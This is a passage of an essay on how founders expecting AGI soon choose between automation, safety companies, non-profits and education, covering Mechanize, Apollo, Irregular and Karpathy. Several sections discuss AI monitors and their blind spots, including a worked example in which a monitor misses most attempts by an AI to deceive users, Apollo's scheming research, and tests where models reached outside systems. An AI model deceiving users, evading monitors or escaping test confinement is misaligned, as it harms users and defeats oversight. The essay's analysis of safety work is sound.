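The founders have also made different predictions about how automation would affect wages. When the company launched, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in work that AI could not do, and that people also receive income from rents, dividends and welfare. Earlier that year, Barnett had estimated a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Drago quotes these estimates and Mechanize's answer that governments already redistribute income on a massive scale and would continue to do so. He doubts that governments would continue once they no longer needed people's labour, and points to oil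 states whose rulers grew rich while most of their citizens did not. Barnett himself had written that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that AGI might then be bad for human welfare.

It is hard to tell whether Mechanize has brought anything forward, partly because its customers could have bought more from its rivals if it had never existed. Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for AI agents to practise accounting and customer support, raised $43 million in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor bought it four months later (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Another rival, Fleet, makes copies of programs such as Excel for models to practise on, and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information.

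Google's interest is evidence on the other side, since companies do not usually discuss paying $1.5 billion for something they could soon get elsewhere. But Google may have been trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and helping it do so would not necessarily make the leading company reach AGI sooner, though it might if the leaders sped up in response.

### Drago's reply

Luke Drago's essay answers Mechanize point by point. He calls the position he attacks "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago objects both to the prediction that the outcome is fixed and to its use as an excuse, since people who believe it need not feel responsible for helping to bring that outcome about.

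Drago's historical counterexample, like Mechanize's example of the Aztecs, comes from Mesoamerica. People there knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but did not use it for carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles. Historians often attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs rather than into carts. He concludes that either societies can choose which technologies to pursue, or they sometimes fail to adopt the best one.

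The example of the wheel is evidence against the claim that societies converge on the same solutions, but it gives less support to hopes of holding AI back. Mesoamerica could do without carts as long as none of its neighbours used them. AI developers in San Francisco and Beijing, however, know a great deal about one another's products, so if one leaves out a useful technique, the others will probably notice.

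Drago's most important example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power once cost too much to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors worried about the climate funded them anyway, which kept producers going until the technology became cheap. Costs fell partly because of a learning curve, in which manufacturers find cheaper methods as they produce more. Drago wants the same for AI that helps people instead of replacing them.

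Barnett and colleagues could accept the whole energy example. They already say that societies can choose between technologies when good substitutes exist, and electricity from a wind turbine runs a fridge as well as electricity from coal. AI that assists a worker is not such a close substitute for AI that replaces her, because the employer still has to pay her salary. So Drago still has to show that assistive AI can do the work an employer needs about as well and as cheaply as AI that replaces the worker. Timing is also a difficulty, because renewable energy needed decades of support and many people who accept the racing argument expect AGI within a few years.

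His argument is stronger when he turns to AI's own history. Google published the research behind the transformer, the design that today's language models use, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Rich donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed. Drago thinks decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but none of these decisions followed automatically from the price of chips. They also suggest that small groups can speed AI up, which should worry anyone who works for Mechanize on the assumption that it makes no difference.

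Drago believes that talented people can steer AI because developers have too few of them. Companies can't improve a model with money alone. They also need the few people who know how, so where those people choose to work affects what companies build. Drago compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start one. He notes that the founders were recruiting, and their essay does end with an invitation to apply for engineering jobs.

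The comparison does not refute Mechanize, because a person can believe that something will happen and still want it to happen sooner. But the job advertisement does show that the founders expected new engineers to affect the date. An engineer deciding whether to apply should assume the same, so she can't dismiss her choice as having no consequences.

Drago's remaining argument is that a harmful product can create demand for whatever protects people from the harm, which he calls a countermarket. Fast food, for example, helps to sell weight-loss drugs. If AI threatens millions of jobs, the workers who hold them will want tools that keep them employable. There are more workers than employers, so a company that serves workers could learn from more customers and improve its product faster. Drago admits that this depends on timing, because if the countermarket starts after mass automation, workers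 may no longer have wages to pay for such tools.

Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, was building for that market. It aimed to give each person an AI model trained on their own data and aligned only to their values. Such a model could learn what an experienced worker knows but has never written down, and use it on the worker's behalf. Drago also favours cheap models that small groups can run on their own machines, and powerful systems for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

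Once a personal model has learnt what an experienced claims adjuster knows, it may be able to adjust claims without her, and her employer would like to have it. Drago's safeguard is that she alone controls the model. That depends on contracts and law as much as on engineering, because an employer could require staff to hand over such models as a condition of employment.

### Choosing which capabilities to speed up

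Mechanize and Drago agree that a founder may reasonably build more capable AI, but they disagree about whether it matters which capabilities come first. Advocates of differential technological development think it does, and want protective capabilities first. Drago refers readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the idea, and to Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin's version, called defensive acceleration, concentrates on technologies that make people harder to attack.

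A founder can do something valuable by getting a technology to the people who need it sooner, even without preventing any technology from arriving. In a hypothetical case, criminals will have a program that finds security flaws in hospital computers by June whatever the founder does. If the founder gets the program to hospitals in March, they have three months to repair the flaws it finds. If hospitals don't get it until September, criminals have three months to break in. Everyone has the program by October in both cases, but in the second, patients have missed operations because the computers were down.

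Drago sees no reason in principle why tools of attack have to come before tools of defence. In practice, many tools serve both sides, including the hospital program. If a start-up publishes it, criminals may download it the same day, long before an overworked IT department has repaired anything. The founder therefore has to restrict who gets it, or build the part that helps only defenders, such as software that installs the repairs.

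The same difficulty affects suppliers of training environments. A company with Mechanize's skills could build environments in which models practise repairing insecure code, and reasonably call this defensive work. But a model that gets better at repairing code also gets better at understanding it, and the developer can sell that skill to customers who want to replace programmers. The supplier has little control over the resulting abilities once it has sold the environment. A company that makes a finished product for a particular user keeps more control, but earns less from frontier developers.

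Defensive work in general is hard to fund, because part of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. A hospital that secures its computers also protects a clinic connected to its network, and the clinic pays nothing. Founders will therefore build less of this technology than society needs unless a government or donor makes up the difference, as governments did for solar power. Drago says that differential development needs focused effort, a lot of capital and a clear view of the problem to avoid. An organisation with ten staff may have all of these except the capital.

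Drago also points out that Mechanize practises differential development itself. Its staff have chosen to automate jobs, which speeds up technology that replaces workers relative to technology that assists them. If the order in which technologies arrive were fixed, that choice could not affect it.

### Whether assistance can compete with replacement

The practical dispute is whether tools that keep people in work can survive in a market that also offers full automation. Early sales won't settle it. Even Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, so both sides predict that a start-up selling such tools will have many happy customers in its first two years.

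Suppose an accounting firm pays a bookkeeper $60,000 a year and spends $5,000 on an AI assistant for her. An autonomous agent could handle the same clients for $30,000, so replacing her would save $35,000. But this year's agent would make 20 mistakes a year that she would have caught, at $2,500 each. Those mistakes would cost the firm $50,000, so it keeps her. Next year's agent would make only 10 such mistakes, costing $25,000, so the firm lets her go. Her assistant has also improved, but there are fewer mistakes for her to catch.

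Drago hopes that some of the bookkeeper's value does not shrink in this way. She may know that one client always forgets to declare the rent from his garage, or that another will leave if nobody calls. If a model she controls can use this knowledge and the firm's agent cannot get it, she may stay worth her salary through several generations of agents. Barnett and colleagues would expect the firm's agent to learn such things eventually.

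Repeated comparisons would help decide between them. Researchers could give the same work to people using AI and to AI alone, count the full cost of each, including salaries and mistakes, and repeat the test whenever a much better model came out. If the advantage of including people held steady, Drago's position would look stronger. If it shrank with every new model, founders of assistive companies would have some idea how long their market might last. The work should include jobs that take weeks and depend on knowing the client, because a short test that supplies all the facts leaves out what Drago thinks people contribute.

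Some newer evidence counts against him. When he wrote in 2025, he could cite forecasts that the year would bring only "stumbling agents", and the researcher Andrej Karpathy had called existing agents "slop". SiliconANGLE reports that by August 2026 coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had strong adoption among large companies. But programming is unusually well suited to automation because a computer can check much of the work by running it, whereas an insurance office has no equivalent program to check whether a grieving customer felt fairly treated.

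Companies may also use coding agents to assist programmers, so adoption alone does not show that the market favours replacement. Payroll records would be better evidence. If firms with access to the best agents kept hiring people to work alongside them, and paid for the assistive tools without a subsidy, a founder would have good reason to think that Drago's market exists.

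## The case for building safety, as a company or a non-profit

Founders who expect AGI soon but don't want to hasten it often turn to safety work. They then have to choose between selling that work and funding it with donations. The choice affects which problems they can work on, because customers pay to solve their own problems, while donors may pay for work that protects other people. Two safety organisations, Apollo Research and Luthien, changed from non-profits to companies around the start of 2026. Both expected the change to help them reach a growing market sooner or on a larger scale.

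### The argument for selling safety

Advocates of safety start-ups concede that markets price safety badly, since much of the harm from a skipped test may fall on people who never dealt with the company. But they still think selling products is the fastest way to get safety tools into wide use.

Advocates of safety start-ups also argue that founders can learn from revenue whether anyone wants their work. A researcher with a grant can spend years on a method for monitoring AI because colleagues and grantmakers find it interesting, and may never learn that no hospital could use it. A start-up selling the same method would find out within months, when hospitals declined to buy it. Advocates accept that the start-up may then abandon its original plan, but they see that as an advantage if the plan was bad.

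Sales are a good sign that a product helps its buyer, but not that it protects anyone else. A bank will pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from revealing account numbers, but it has much less reason to pay for one that stops the chatbot from helping someone trick another bank's customers.

A product can also spread more easily than a research finding. An executive who reads a paper about AI failures has to understand the risk, believe it and find someone to act on it, but she only has to approve a purchase if a vendor sells a working tool. Once companies can buy the tool, a government can require them to use it. Advocates cite Volvo, which gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt and by one estimate saved about a million lives. Volvo could afford to lose some sales, but a start-up with one product and eight months of cash would find it much harder to give away its main invention.

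Start-ups can add checks at points that the frontier developers do not control. An AI agent's actions pass through several companies' software, much as a card payment passes through the shop's terminal, a payment processor, the card network and the bank, each of which can help to stop fraud. If an employee asks an agent to book a trip, the travel app may filter the request, the model may refuse part of it, and a monitor may block a suspicious payment.

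Suppose each of these three checks catches 80 per cent of harmful actions. If they fail independently, 0.8 per cent of harmful actions get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three use the same model to judge what is harmful, they will miss many of the same cases, and as many as 20 per cent could get through. A start-up therefore improves safety most when its check works differently from those already in place.

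Investors also have far more money than safety donors. Flapping Airplanes, an AI start-up, raised $180 million in one round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. A donor who cares about AI safety would probably have given the money to another good safety project, whereas a typical investor might have put it into something unrelated, such as a food delivery app. Suppose a founder can do $3 million worth of good with $1 million, and another safety group could have done $2 million worth with it. Taking the money from the donor adds $1 million worth of good, while taking it from the investor adds nearly $3 million worth. This advantage shrinks if the investor specialises in safety and would otherwise have backed a different safety company.

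Advocates also think gaps in a market last longer than people assume. Companies could take payments online in the 1990s, but programmers had to wait for Stripe, founded in 2010, to make it easy. Even if someone else would eventually build the same safety product, building it six months sooner could put it on sale by the time companies begin to deploy a dangerous system. Short timelines make those months more valuable. But the founder can take credit only for the six months, just as Mechanize can take credit only for hastening automation. A frontier developer may also add the same feature to its own product in the meantime.

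In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson describes co-founding Andon Labs, an AI safety company that joined the start-up investor Y Combinator and soon gave up its first idea. Three weeks later it had revenue from a new one, largely because people in AI safety had introduced the founders to a customer. Andon Labs sells mainly to researchers. Petersson likes spending time with them but admits there are few of them, and he advises founders in such a small market to charge more, since their customers often have no alternative. He thinks founders usually have more counterfactual impact than employees of a large AI lab, because a founder can build something that would not otherwise exist.

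Petersson thinks AGI within five years is likely enough to act on, and admits that he may believe this partly because he wants to. He defines an organisation's impact as magnitude (how much it changes) multiplied by direction (how good or bad the change is). In his view, some altruistic people worry so much about direction that they stay small. But the same formula makes a small error in direction more harmful when the organisation is large. A non-profit with a magnitude of 1 and a direction of 0.9 has an impact of 0.9. A company with a magnitude of 20 and a direction of 0.1 has an impact of 2, but if its investors push that direction down to minus 0.1, its impact becomes minus 2.

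Other advocates expect most safety start-ups to fail and a few to matter enormously. Such odds suit an investor with shares in a hundred companies better than a founder who has only one. A founder who cares only about the total effect on safety might accept them anyway. She should first check that failure would not leave the world worse off, as it would if the company spent its last year selling capability tools to survive.

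### The advice to try a non-profit first

Some people who advise on AI safety careers tell founders to try a non-profit first, and to start a company only if grantmakers turn them down. They agree that donors distort an organisation's priorities, since a researcher may choose projects to please a grantmaker. But most safety donors want AI to be safer, so a researcher who pleases them probably stays close to her purpose. Customers mostly want their own problems solved quickly, so a team with one spare month will build the feature they keep asking for before one that would protect the public.

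This advice is most persuasive for work with no obvious buyer. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, favours companies for some kinds of safety work but makes exceptions for theory and most work on AI governance. He thinks investors would push such organisations towards something easier to sell (*The case for AGI safety products*, 2026). Founders can also make useful software without selling shares. Hobbhahn praises Inspect and Docent, two tools for testing and observing AI, and non-profit entities built both.

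A non-profit has more trouble when the work is expensive. Theorists mostly need salaries, but a group that automates its safety tests also needs computing power. Hobbhahn expects that it will be possible to spend between $10 million and $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. A project costing $100 million would use more than half of what some of the largest safety grantmakers give away in a year.

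Grants can also be slow. Luthien complained that grant decisions came too slowly for the market it hoped to influence, and it was still waiting for the American tax authority to rule on whether donations to it were tax-deductible. It became a company partly because it had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that accepts only for-profit organisations. These are good reasons to want a different legal form, but they don't affect whether Luthien's products make AI safer.

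Hobbhahn suggests postponing the choice between a company and a non-profit. A funder would pay for six months of exploration and decide afterwards whether the money counted as an investment or a donation. The founders would start a company if they found customers whose needs matched their safety goals, and a non-profit if they didn't.

### How Apollo Research changed its legal form

Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing to share the goals of its makers. It began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a non-profit that handles money and legal duties for smaller projects. It was still asking for funding when it published *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024).

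Apollo is now a public benefit corporation (PBC), an American type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The law lets those directors put safety before profit but leaves them to decide how much profit to give up. Apollo Research (2026) announced the change on 20 January 2026, explaining that it would be hard to meet growing demand for its research and evaluations as a non-profit. It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y. It also bought its intellectual property from the old non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer, so the investors did not get donor-funded research for free.

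Before the change, Apollo's leaders had described how a product can displace the research it is supposed to fund. Suppose a safety group sells software to pay for five researchers. A large customer threatens to leave over a fault, so two researchers spend a month helping the engineers. The customer stays, and others ask for more features. The group hires people who want to build products and takes money from investors who like the software. Each decision helps the group survive, which the research depends on, so nobody objects until the researchers have become engineers. Apollo's leaders thought profit had a stronger pull than safety because sales and growth are much easier to see than a reduction in risk.

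Apollo has taken some precautions. It has a separate product team, and donors still pay for part of its research and governance work. One of the three seats on its board belongs to an independent "mission director", who may put the mission before other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, was the first to hold the seat, and Apollo plans to add a second when the board grows to six. The other two directors can still outvote the mission director, unless the role comes with a veto.

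So far, Apollo's product has not displaced its research. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company made evaluating today's models its second priority, behind more fundamental research into whether future models will scheme. If the product were displacing research, we would expect the opposite, since fundamental research is harder to sell than evaluations. The product, Watcher, blocks or reports dangerous actions by coding agents. Apollo claims in *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* that it monitors trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, every month. But Apollo has been a company for less than a year, and its investors may become more demanding if growth slows.

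The product has also given Apollo a conflict of interest. While selling its own monitor, Apollo has tested the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their coding agents. A serious flaw in OpenAI's monitor could win customers for Watcher, but Apollo could also lose a research partner if its report were harsh. Apollo has published rules on conflicts of interest, and it has shown some willingness to disappoint a partner. According to its *Scheming research* page, it declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo would find it harder to refuse Anthropic if Anthropic supplied half of its revenue.

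### Whether safety work helps developers race

Critics of safety work, whether companies sell it or non-profits give it away, argue that it may let developers race harder. A developer with a better way to control its models could release a more capable model, or let its agents do more without permission, and get further ahead at the same level of risk. On this view, AI's mistakes are useful because they slow people down. For example, a lawyer who has caught an agent inventing court cases will not let it file documents by itself. Some critics also fear that governments and companies would use AI that always worked for things like surveillance of whole populations.

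Advocates reply that developers race for money and national security, and would do so even without better safety techniques. If that is right, withholding a monitor makes the systems less safe without slowing the race. One advocate of alignment start-ups guessed that voluntary restraint slows capability progress by at most 5 per cent and probably halves safety progress, though he admitted that such effects were hard to estimate. He reasoned that far more people work on capability than on safety, so a few people holding back affects safety much more than capability.

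Many alignment researchers seem to agree with him. In a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers, about 70 per cent rejected the claim that nobody should do alignment research that might also advance capabilities. This is weak evidence about the trade-off, because researchers who accepted the claim might have had to give up their own projects.

Whether a safety product reduces total harm depends on how much more its customers use AI because of it. If a monitor stops a fraction *c* of harmful actions, total harm stays the same when use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). Use would have to double to cancel out the benefit of a monitor that stops half of harmful actions, and grow tenfold for one that stops 90 per cent. This counts only the growth that the monitor causes. If competition would have made customers double their use anyway, a monitor that stops half of harmful actions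 still halves the harm that would have occurred without it.

A single figure for *c* can hide a more serious problem. Suppose a monitor stops 90 per cent of everyday mistakes, such as deleted files, but only 10 per cent of attempts by an AI system to deceive its users. Customers see fewer mistakes, trust their agents more and triple their use. Compared with their old levels, everyday mistakes fall to 30 per cent and successful deception rises to 270 per cent. Customers would probably be very pleased with the product, because deleted files are much easier to notice than successful deception.

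Hobbhahn's case for safety products depends on avoiding that result. He thinks some methods that deal with ordinary failures will also work against rarer, more dangerous ones. For example, access controls that stop a dishonest employee from copying files may also stop a misaligned AI system. He says anyone who doubts that today's safety work carries over to much more capable systems should also doubt his case.

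A reader who was thinking of building safety monitors told Hobbhahn he shared the critics' worry that they would only make AI reliable enough to sell. Apollo agreed that monitors could make commercial AI more useful, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since developers already employ hundreds of people to do that. The reader pointed out that more useful AI also makes developers more profitable, which would help them pay for the next model. One start-up's customers would hardly affect a company of Anthropic's size, but a large monitoring industry might.

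### Mission drift and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Another objection is that safety companies almost always drift into making things worse. Critics often point to Anthropic, which began as a company devoted to safety and now sells some of the most capable models. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

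This is a large exception, because a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when a company is most tempted to continue. If Anthropic's near tie with OpenAI in late 2026 means that neither has a significant lead, the new policy would not require Anthropic to pause, however poor its safeguards were.

The change may still have been reasonable. If Anthropic paused alone, a less careful company might take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the company was managing to race to win while putting safety first. He also rejected the common view that every developer would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, competitors would be unlikely to pause too. Other defenders of the company point out that it has used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its pause in outside cyber tests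 in 2026 is also evidence that it has not abandoned caution.

Even if Anthropic did drift, its case proves little about safety companies in general, because critics chose it as an example on the grounds that they think it has drifted. Suppose one person believes that 1 in 5 safety companies drift and another believes that 4 in 5 do. A company picked at random would be four times as likely to have drifted if the second person were right, so finding that it had would be evidence for their view. But critics looking for a company that had drifted could probably have found one whichever person was right, so their example does little to settle the disagreement.

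OpenAI is a second example. Its founders were already influenced by money in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, so its history doesn't show that founders should avoid companies. OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) only in October 2025. According to Associated Press (2025), the non-profit still formally controls the PBC, but the PBC can profit from its technology more easily.

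Both examples are frontier developers, which need billions of dollars for computing and lose customers if their models fall behind. A company that sells monitors to hospitals has neither problem. If it drifts, the more likely cause is what its customers ask for. Hobbhahn describes a company that sells safety evaluations to AI labs and finds that the labs will pay more for capability evaluations and training environments. If it accepted that work, it would be in the same business as Mechanize.

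A better study of drift would begin with every safety company founded in a given year, including those that later closed. Researchers would record each company's stated purpose and what it sold, then check both again five years later. They should do the same for non-profits, because a research group that spends a decade pleasing grantmakers can also drift from its purpose.

### Irregular after its testing failures

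Irregular is a useful case because it grew quickly while its safety work was going wrong. Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the millions of dollars, so the investors who valued it at $450 million that year were paying mainly for future growth. Its customers include the developers whose models it tests, which puts them in much the same position as a company that pays its own auditor.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure for the faulty tests in which four developers' models reached outside systems, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The time pressure may have come from developers hurrying to release their models. Irregular's growth may also have contributed, since a small firm with several very large clients can be short of time even without a race.

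Irregular kept growing all the same. By September 2026, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, it had 50 employees and was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation, more than three times that of a year earlier, though the terms could still change. Omer Nevo, its chief technology officer, said its work with the major labs had expanded over the past year.

These figures cast doubt on the claim that revenue is a good test of safety work. Lahav says his team fixed the problem the same day, and customers may have stayed because they judged the error minor and the firm otherwise excellent. But they may also have stayed because few other firms could do the tests. Irregular's sales would look the same either way, so an outsider can't use them to judge the quality of its testing.

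Advocates also argue that companies fail more visibly than non-profits, so others can learn from their mistakes. A bankruptcy is easy to notice, but Bloomberg found that Lahav had disclosed few technical details of the error, and that an 11,000-word post he published in August did not cover them. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) does report that Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on running such tests securely.

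Irregular may also be moving from testing models towards helping to build them. Nevo says the company strengthens models' defensive abilities and helps train them to be safer. This could be valuable safety work, but it is close to the situation Hobbhahn warns about, in which an evaluator starts supplying training environments because its customers want them. To judge this work, an outsider would need to know what the models learn from Irregular and whether the same training also makes them better at attacking systems.

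Hobbhahn thinks leaders of safety companies need to care about extreme risks, because customers won't ask for protection from a disaster that has never happened. But Lahav puts the chance of human extinction by the end of the decade very close to zero. If Irregular still develops good defences against rare catastrophes, founders' motives probably matter less than Hobbhahn expects.

### A test that a founder can apply

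Before taking money, a founder can ask who will pay, what they would buy instead, and whether her product reduces risk or only makes AI easier to deploy. For example, she might want to sell an insurance company a tool that monitors its coding agents.

The insurer will pay to prevent harm to itself, so the founder could list every harm she wants the monitor to prevent and mark those that would cost the insurer money. The insurer will probably pay to stop an agent from leaking customers' records, but not to stop one from helping to write malware that attacks a hospital. To protect the hospital, she would need a donor to pay for the work or a law requiring someone to pay for it. If a frontier developer is paying instead, she should find out whether it can stop her from publishing a bad result, or cut off her access to its models after she does.

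The insurer also has other monitors to choose from. Anthropic's own system for its coding agents, called auto mode, already decides whether to allow or block an agent's next action. Suppose the insurer's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a month. The developer's monitor would stop 70 of them and the founder's would stop 85. Her counterfactual impact is the additional 15 harmful actions stopped each month. If she compared her monitor with no monitor, she would credit herself with all 85.

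That reduction of 15 assumes the insurer runs the same number of agents either way. If the founder's monitor makes the insurer confident enough to run three times as many, they will attempt 300 harmful actions a month. Her monitor will miss 45 of them, compared with the 30 the developer's monitor missed before, so the agents will do more harm even though her monitor is better. Before the sale, she could ask the insurer how many agents it plans to run without her monitor, then count how many it is running a year later. She should also look at similar companies that kept the developer's monitor, since they may have tripled their agents too.

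A founder's views may change once she has staff to pay. Hobbhahn worries about motivated reasoning, because almost any step away from safety can be justified as helping in the long run. A founder who gets a lucrative offer to build training environments can tell herself that the profit will pay for safety research, and she may be right. She will judge that more fairly if she has already decided how much of the company's income may come from such work. She could write the limit into her agreement with investors and have an independent director check the accounts against it each year.

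## The case for education

Some founders have decided to teach people about the risks of AI, because safety companies need staff who understand those risks and good laws on AI depend on officials and voters who understand them too.

Smaller AI organisations use the word "education" for three aims that take effect at different speeds. Some want to help ordinary people keep control over their lives as AI takes on more work, which could require years of study and bring benefits over a lifetime. Others train people to work on AI safety, which has no effect until a student starts useful work. That may take months for an experienced engineer and years for a new undergraduate. The third aim is to inform the public and officials. An official working on a draft rule can use a lesson the next day, but a change in public opinion may have no effect until the next election.

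### Andrej Karpathy and Eureka Labs

Andrej Karpathy was teaching long before he became well known in AI. In 2006, as a student, he began posting videos on how to solve a Rubik's cube quickly, and they passed nine million views, according to La Nación's *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA*. He later created Stanford's first course on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and enrolment grew from 150 in 2015 to 750 in 2017. In between his teaching projects he was a founding researcher at OpenAI and led the Autopilot team at Tesla. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left again in February 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?*

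In July 2024, Karpathy founded Eureka Labs. In his announcement, quoted in *Introducing Eureka Labs* (Willison, 2024), he described his earlier work combining AI and education as "side quests to my 'real job'". At Eureka, a teacher would design each course and an AI assistant would guide students through it. The first course, LLM101n, would teach people with very little computer science background to build a chatbot from scratch.

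In October 2025, in the podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he was working on education rather than AI research. "I feel some amount of determinism around the things that AI labs are doing," Karpathy replied. He thought he could help at a lab, but added, "I don't know that I would uniquely improve it." His big fear was that AI would develop without people having much part in it, and that "humanity gets disempowered by it". He thought education could prevent a future like those in *WALL-E* and *Idiocracy*, films in which people have become helpless or stupid. He also thought he could contribute more in education than by making a small improvement at a frontier lab.

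He compared his plan to Starfleet Academy, the elite school for spaceship crews in *Star Trek*. Some students would attend in person and full-time, and anyone in the world could use a more limited digital version. His standard for good teaching was a tutor who had taught him Korean. After a short conversation she knew what he understood, and she then gave him material that was neither too easy nor too hard, so only his own memory held him back. He thought no AI system could yet do this, and said he was "waiting for that capability." Meanwhile he was building a more conventional course, for which he still had to hire teaching assistants.

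On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced his move to Anthropic. He expected the next few years at the frontier of large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, to be "especially formative", and he was excited to "get back to R&D". He remained "deeply passionate about education" and planned to resume his work on it "in time". The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI* reports that he would set up a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the initial stage of training a model. He was still at Anthropic in late November, according to La Nación.

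Karpathy's opinion of AI agents had changed before he joined Anthropic. In the October interview, he guessed that it would take about a decade to make agents work like an employee or an intern. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him writing on 26 December that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". In his announcement, he did not say that he went back to a lab because he now expected AGI sooner, that education pays off too late, or that he had come to think he could uniquely improve a lab's work.

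The move does illustrate a risk for small educational organisations that depend on one rare teacher, since they can lose years if an AGI developer hires that teacher. Eureka's first course was unfinished after fifteen months, and seven months later its founder put aside his work on it. Patel had already pointed out that Eureka would need to find a Karpathy in every subject it taught.

### What separates Karpathy from Mechanize

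The founders of Mechanize also think the course of AI is largely fixed, but they want to speed up full automation because they expect it to bring people great benefits. In 2025 Karpathy thought the technology could succeed completely while people did badly. If the future turned out like *WALL-E*, he told Patel, "I don't even care if there are Dyson spheres", meaning vast structures that would collect the energy of a star. He and Mechanize disagree about whether a good life for people comes with the technology or needs separate work.

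Karpathy also applied his determinism to his own career. If the labs will do much the same things whoever works for them, one more researcher changes little, so he looked for work that fewer people could do. The same reasoning applies to education. Karpathy expected many people to build AI tutors, so Eureka would make a difference only if it taught better than the others, or sooner. His record as a teacher makes that believable. A founder without such a record would need another reason to think her course would add much to what students can already find.

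His hope that learning will keep people from being disempowered is harder to defend. As evidence that people flourish when they don't have to work, he cited aristocrats and the ancient Greeks, some of whom spent their free time improving their minds and bodies. But aristocrats also had land and servants. A translator who loses her job to an AI system has free time but no such wealth, and studying physics will not give her a share in the system. Knowledge can still help her in smaller ways, such as working out which assumption was wrong when a bank uses an AI model to refuse her a loan, although she may also need a court or a regulator that can make the bank reconsider.

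### How BlueDot Impact and 80,000 Hours set their priorities

Most organisations that teach people about AI risk have a narrower aim than Karpathy's. In 2021 a few people in Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but could not find out where to start, so they set up reading groups. The groups grew into BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its first AI safety course, in 2022, had 400 participants. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million, and it plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. The $71 million is close to the $80 million that investors put into Irregular in one round, so an educational non-profit can sometimes raise about as much as a safety company.

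BlueDot Impact's leaders think AI safety is short of people and that teaching is one way to supply them. BlueDot tells prospective staff that "training alone isn't enough" and that it wants to get people "working on the most important problems". It therefore offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to enter the field, and similar sums to those who start a new project. It also runs an Incubator Week for people who want to found organisations. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed one in London with an application deadline of 26 May 2026. A graduate of the first Incubator Week helped to run the next two and is now building an AI safety company. People involved with the programme also say that at least four start-ups came out of BlueDot's course on AGI strategy.

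80,000 Hours, the careers non-profit, had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but also gave advice about many others. In April 2025 it decided to focus its new work on AGI. The staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that people had a limited time to influence it before governments settled the laws on it. They stopped most new work on unrelated causes and accepted that those causes would become more neglected. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) also suggests that other organisations consider whether to choose projects that produce results sooner, whatever cause they work on.

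Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the date in that announcement from 2030 to "within the next decade". Its staff now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The organisation kept its strategy and still concentrates on advanced AI, including systems that seek power against people's wishes and the use of AI to seize control of a country (80,000 Hours, 2026). Its staff think AI will likely be able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks by 2040, a deliberately cautious date. Part of their argument does not depend on the exact year, because laws are easiest to shape while legislators are still writing them.

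Shorter AI timelines affected which projects 80,000 Hours chose. In January 2021 it paused its headhunting service, which gave employers lists of promising candidates, because early data suggested that career advice did more good for the money. It restarted the service in 2023. By then its staff knew more candidates and more employers had suitable jobs. The staff also thought powerful AI was more likely to come soon, so they preferred work with quick results.

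### What the placement figures measure

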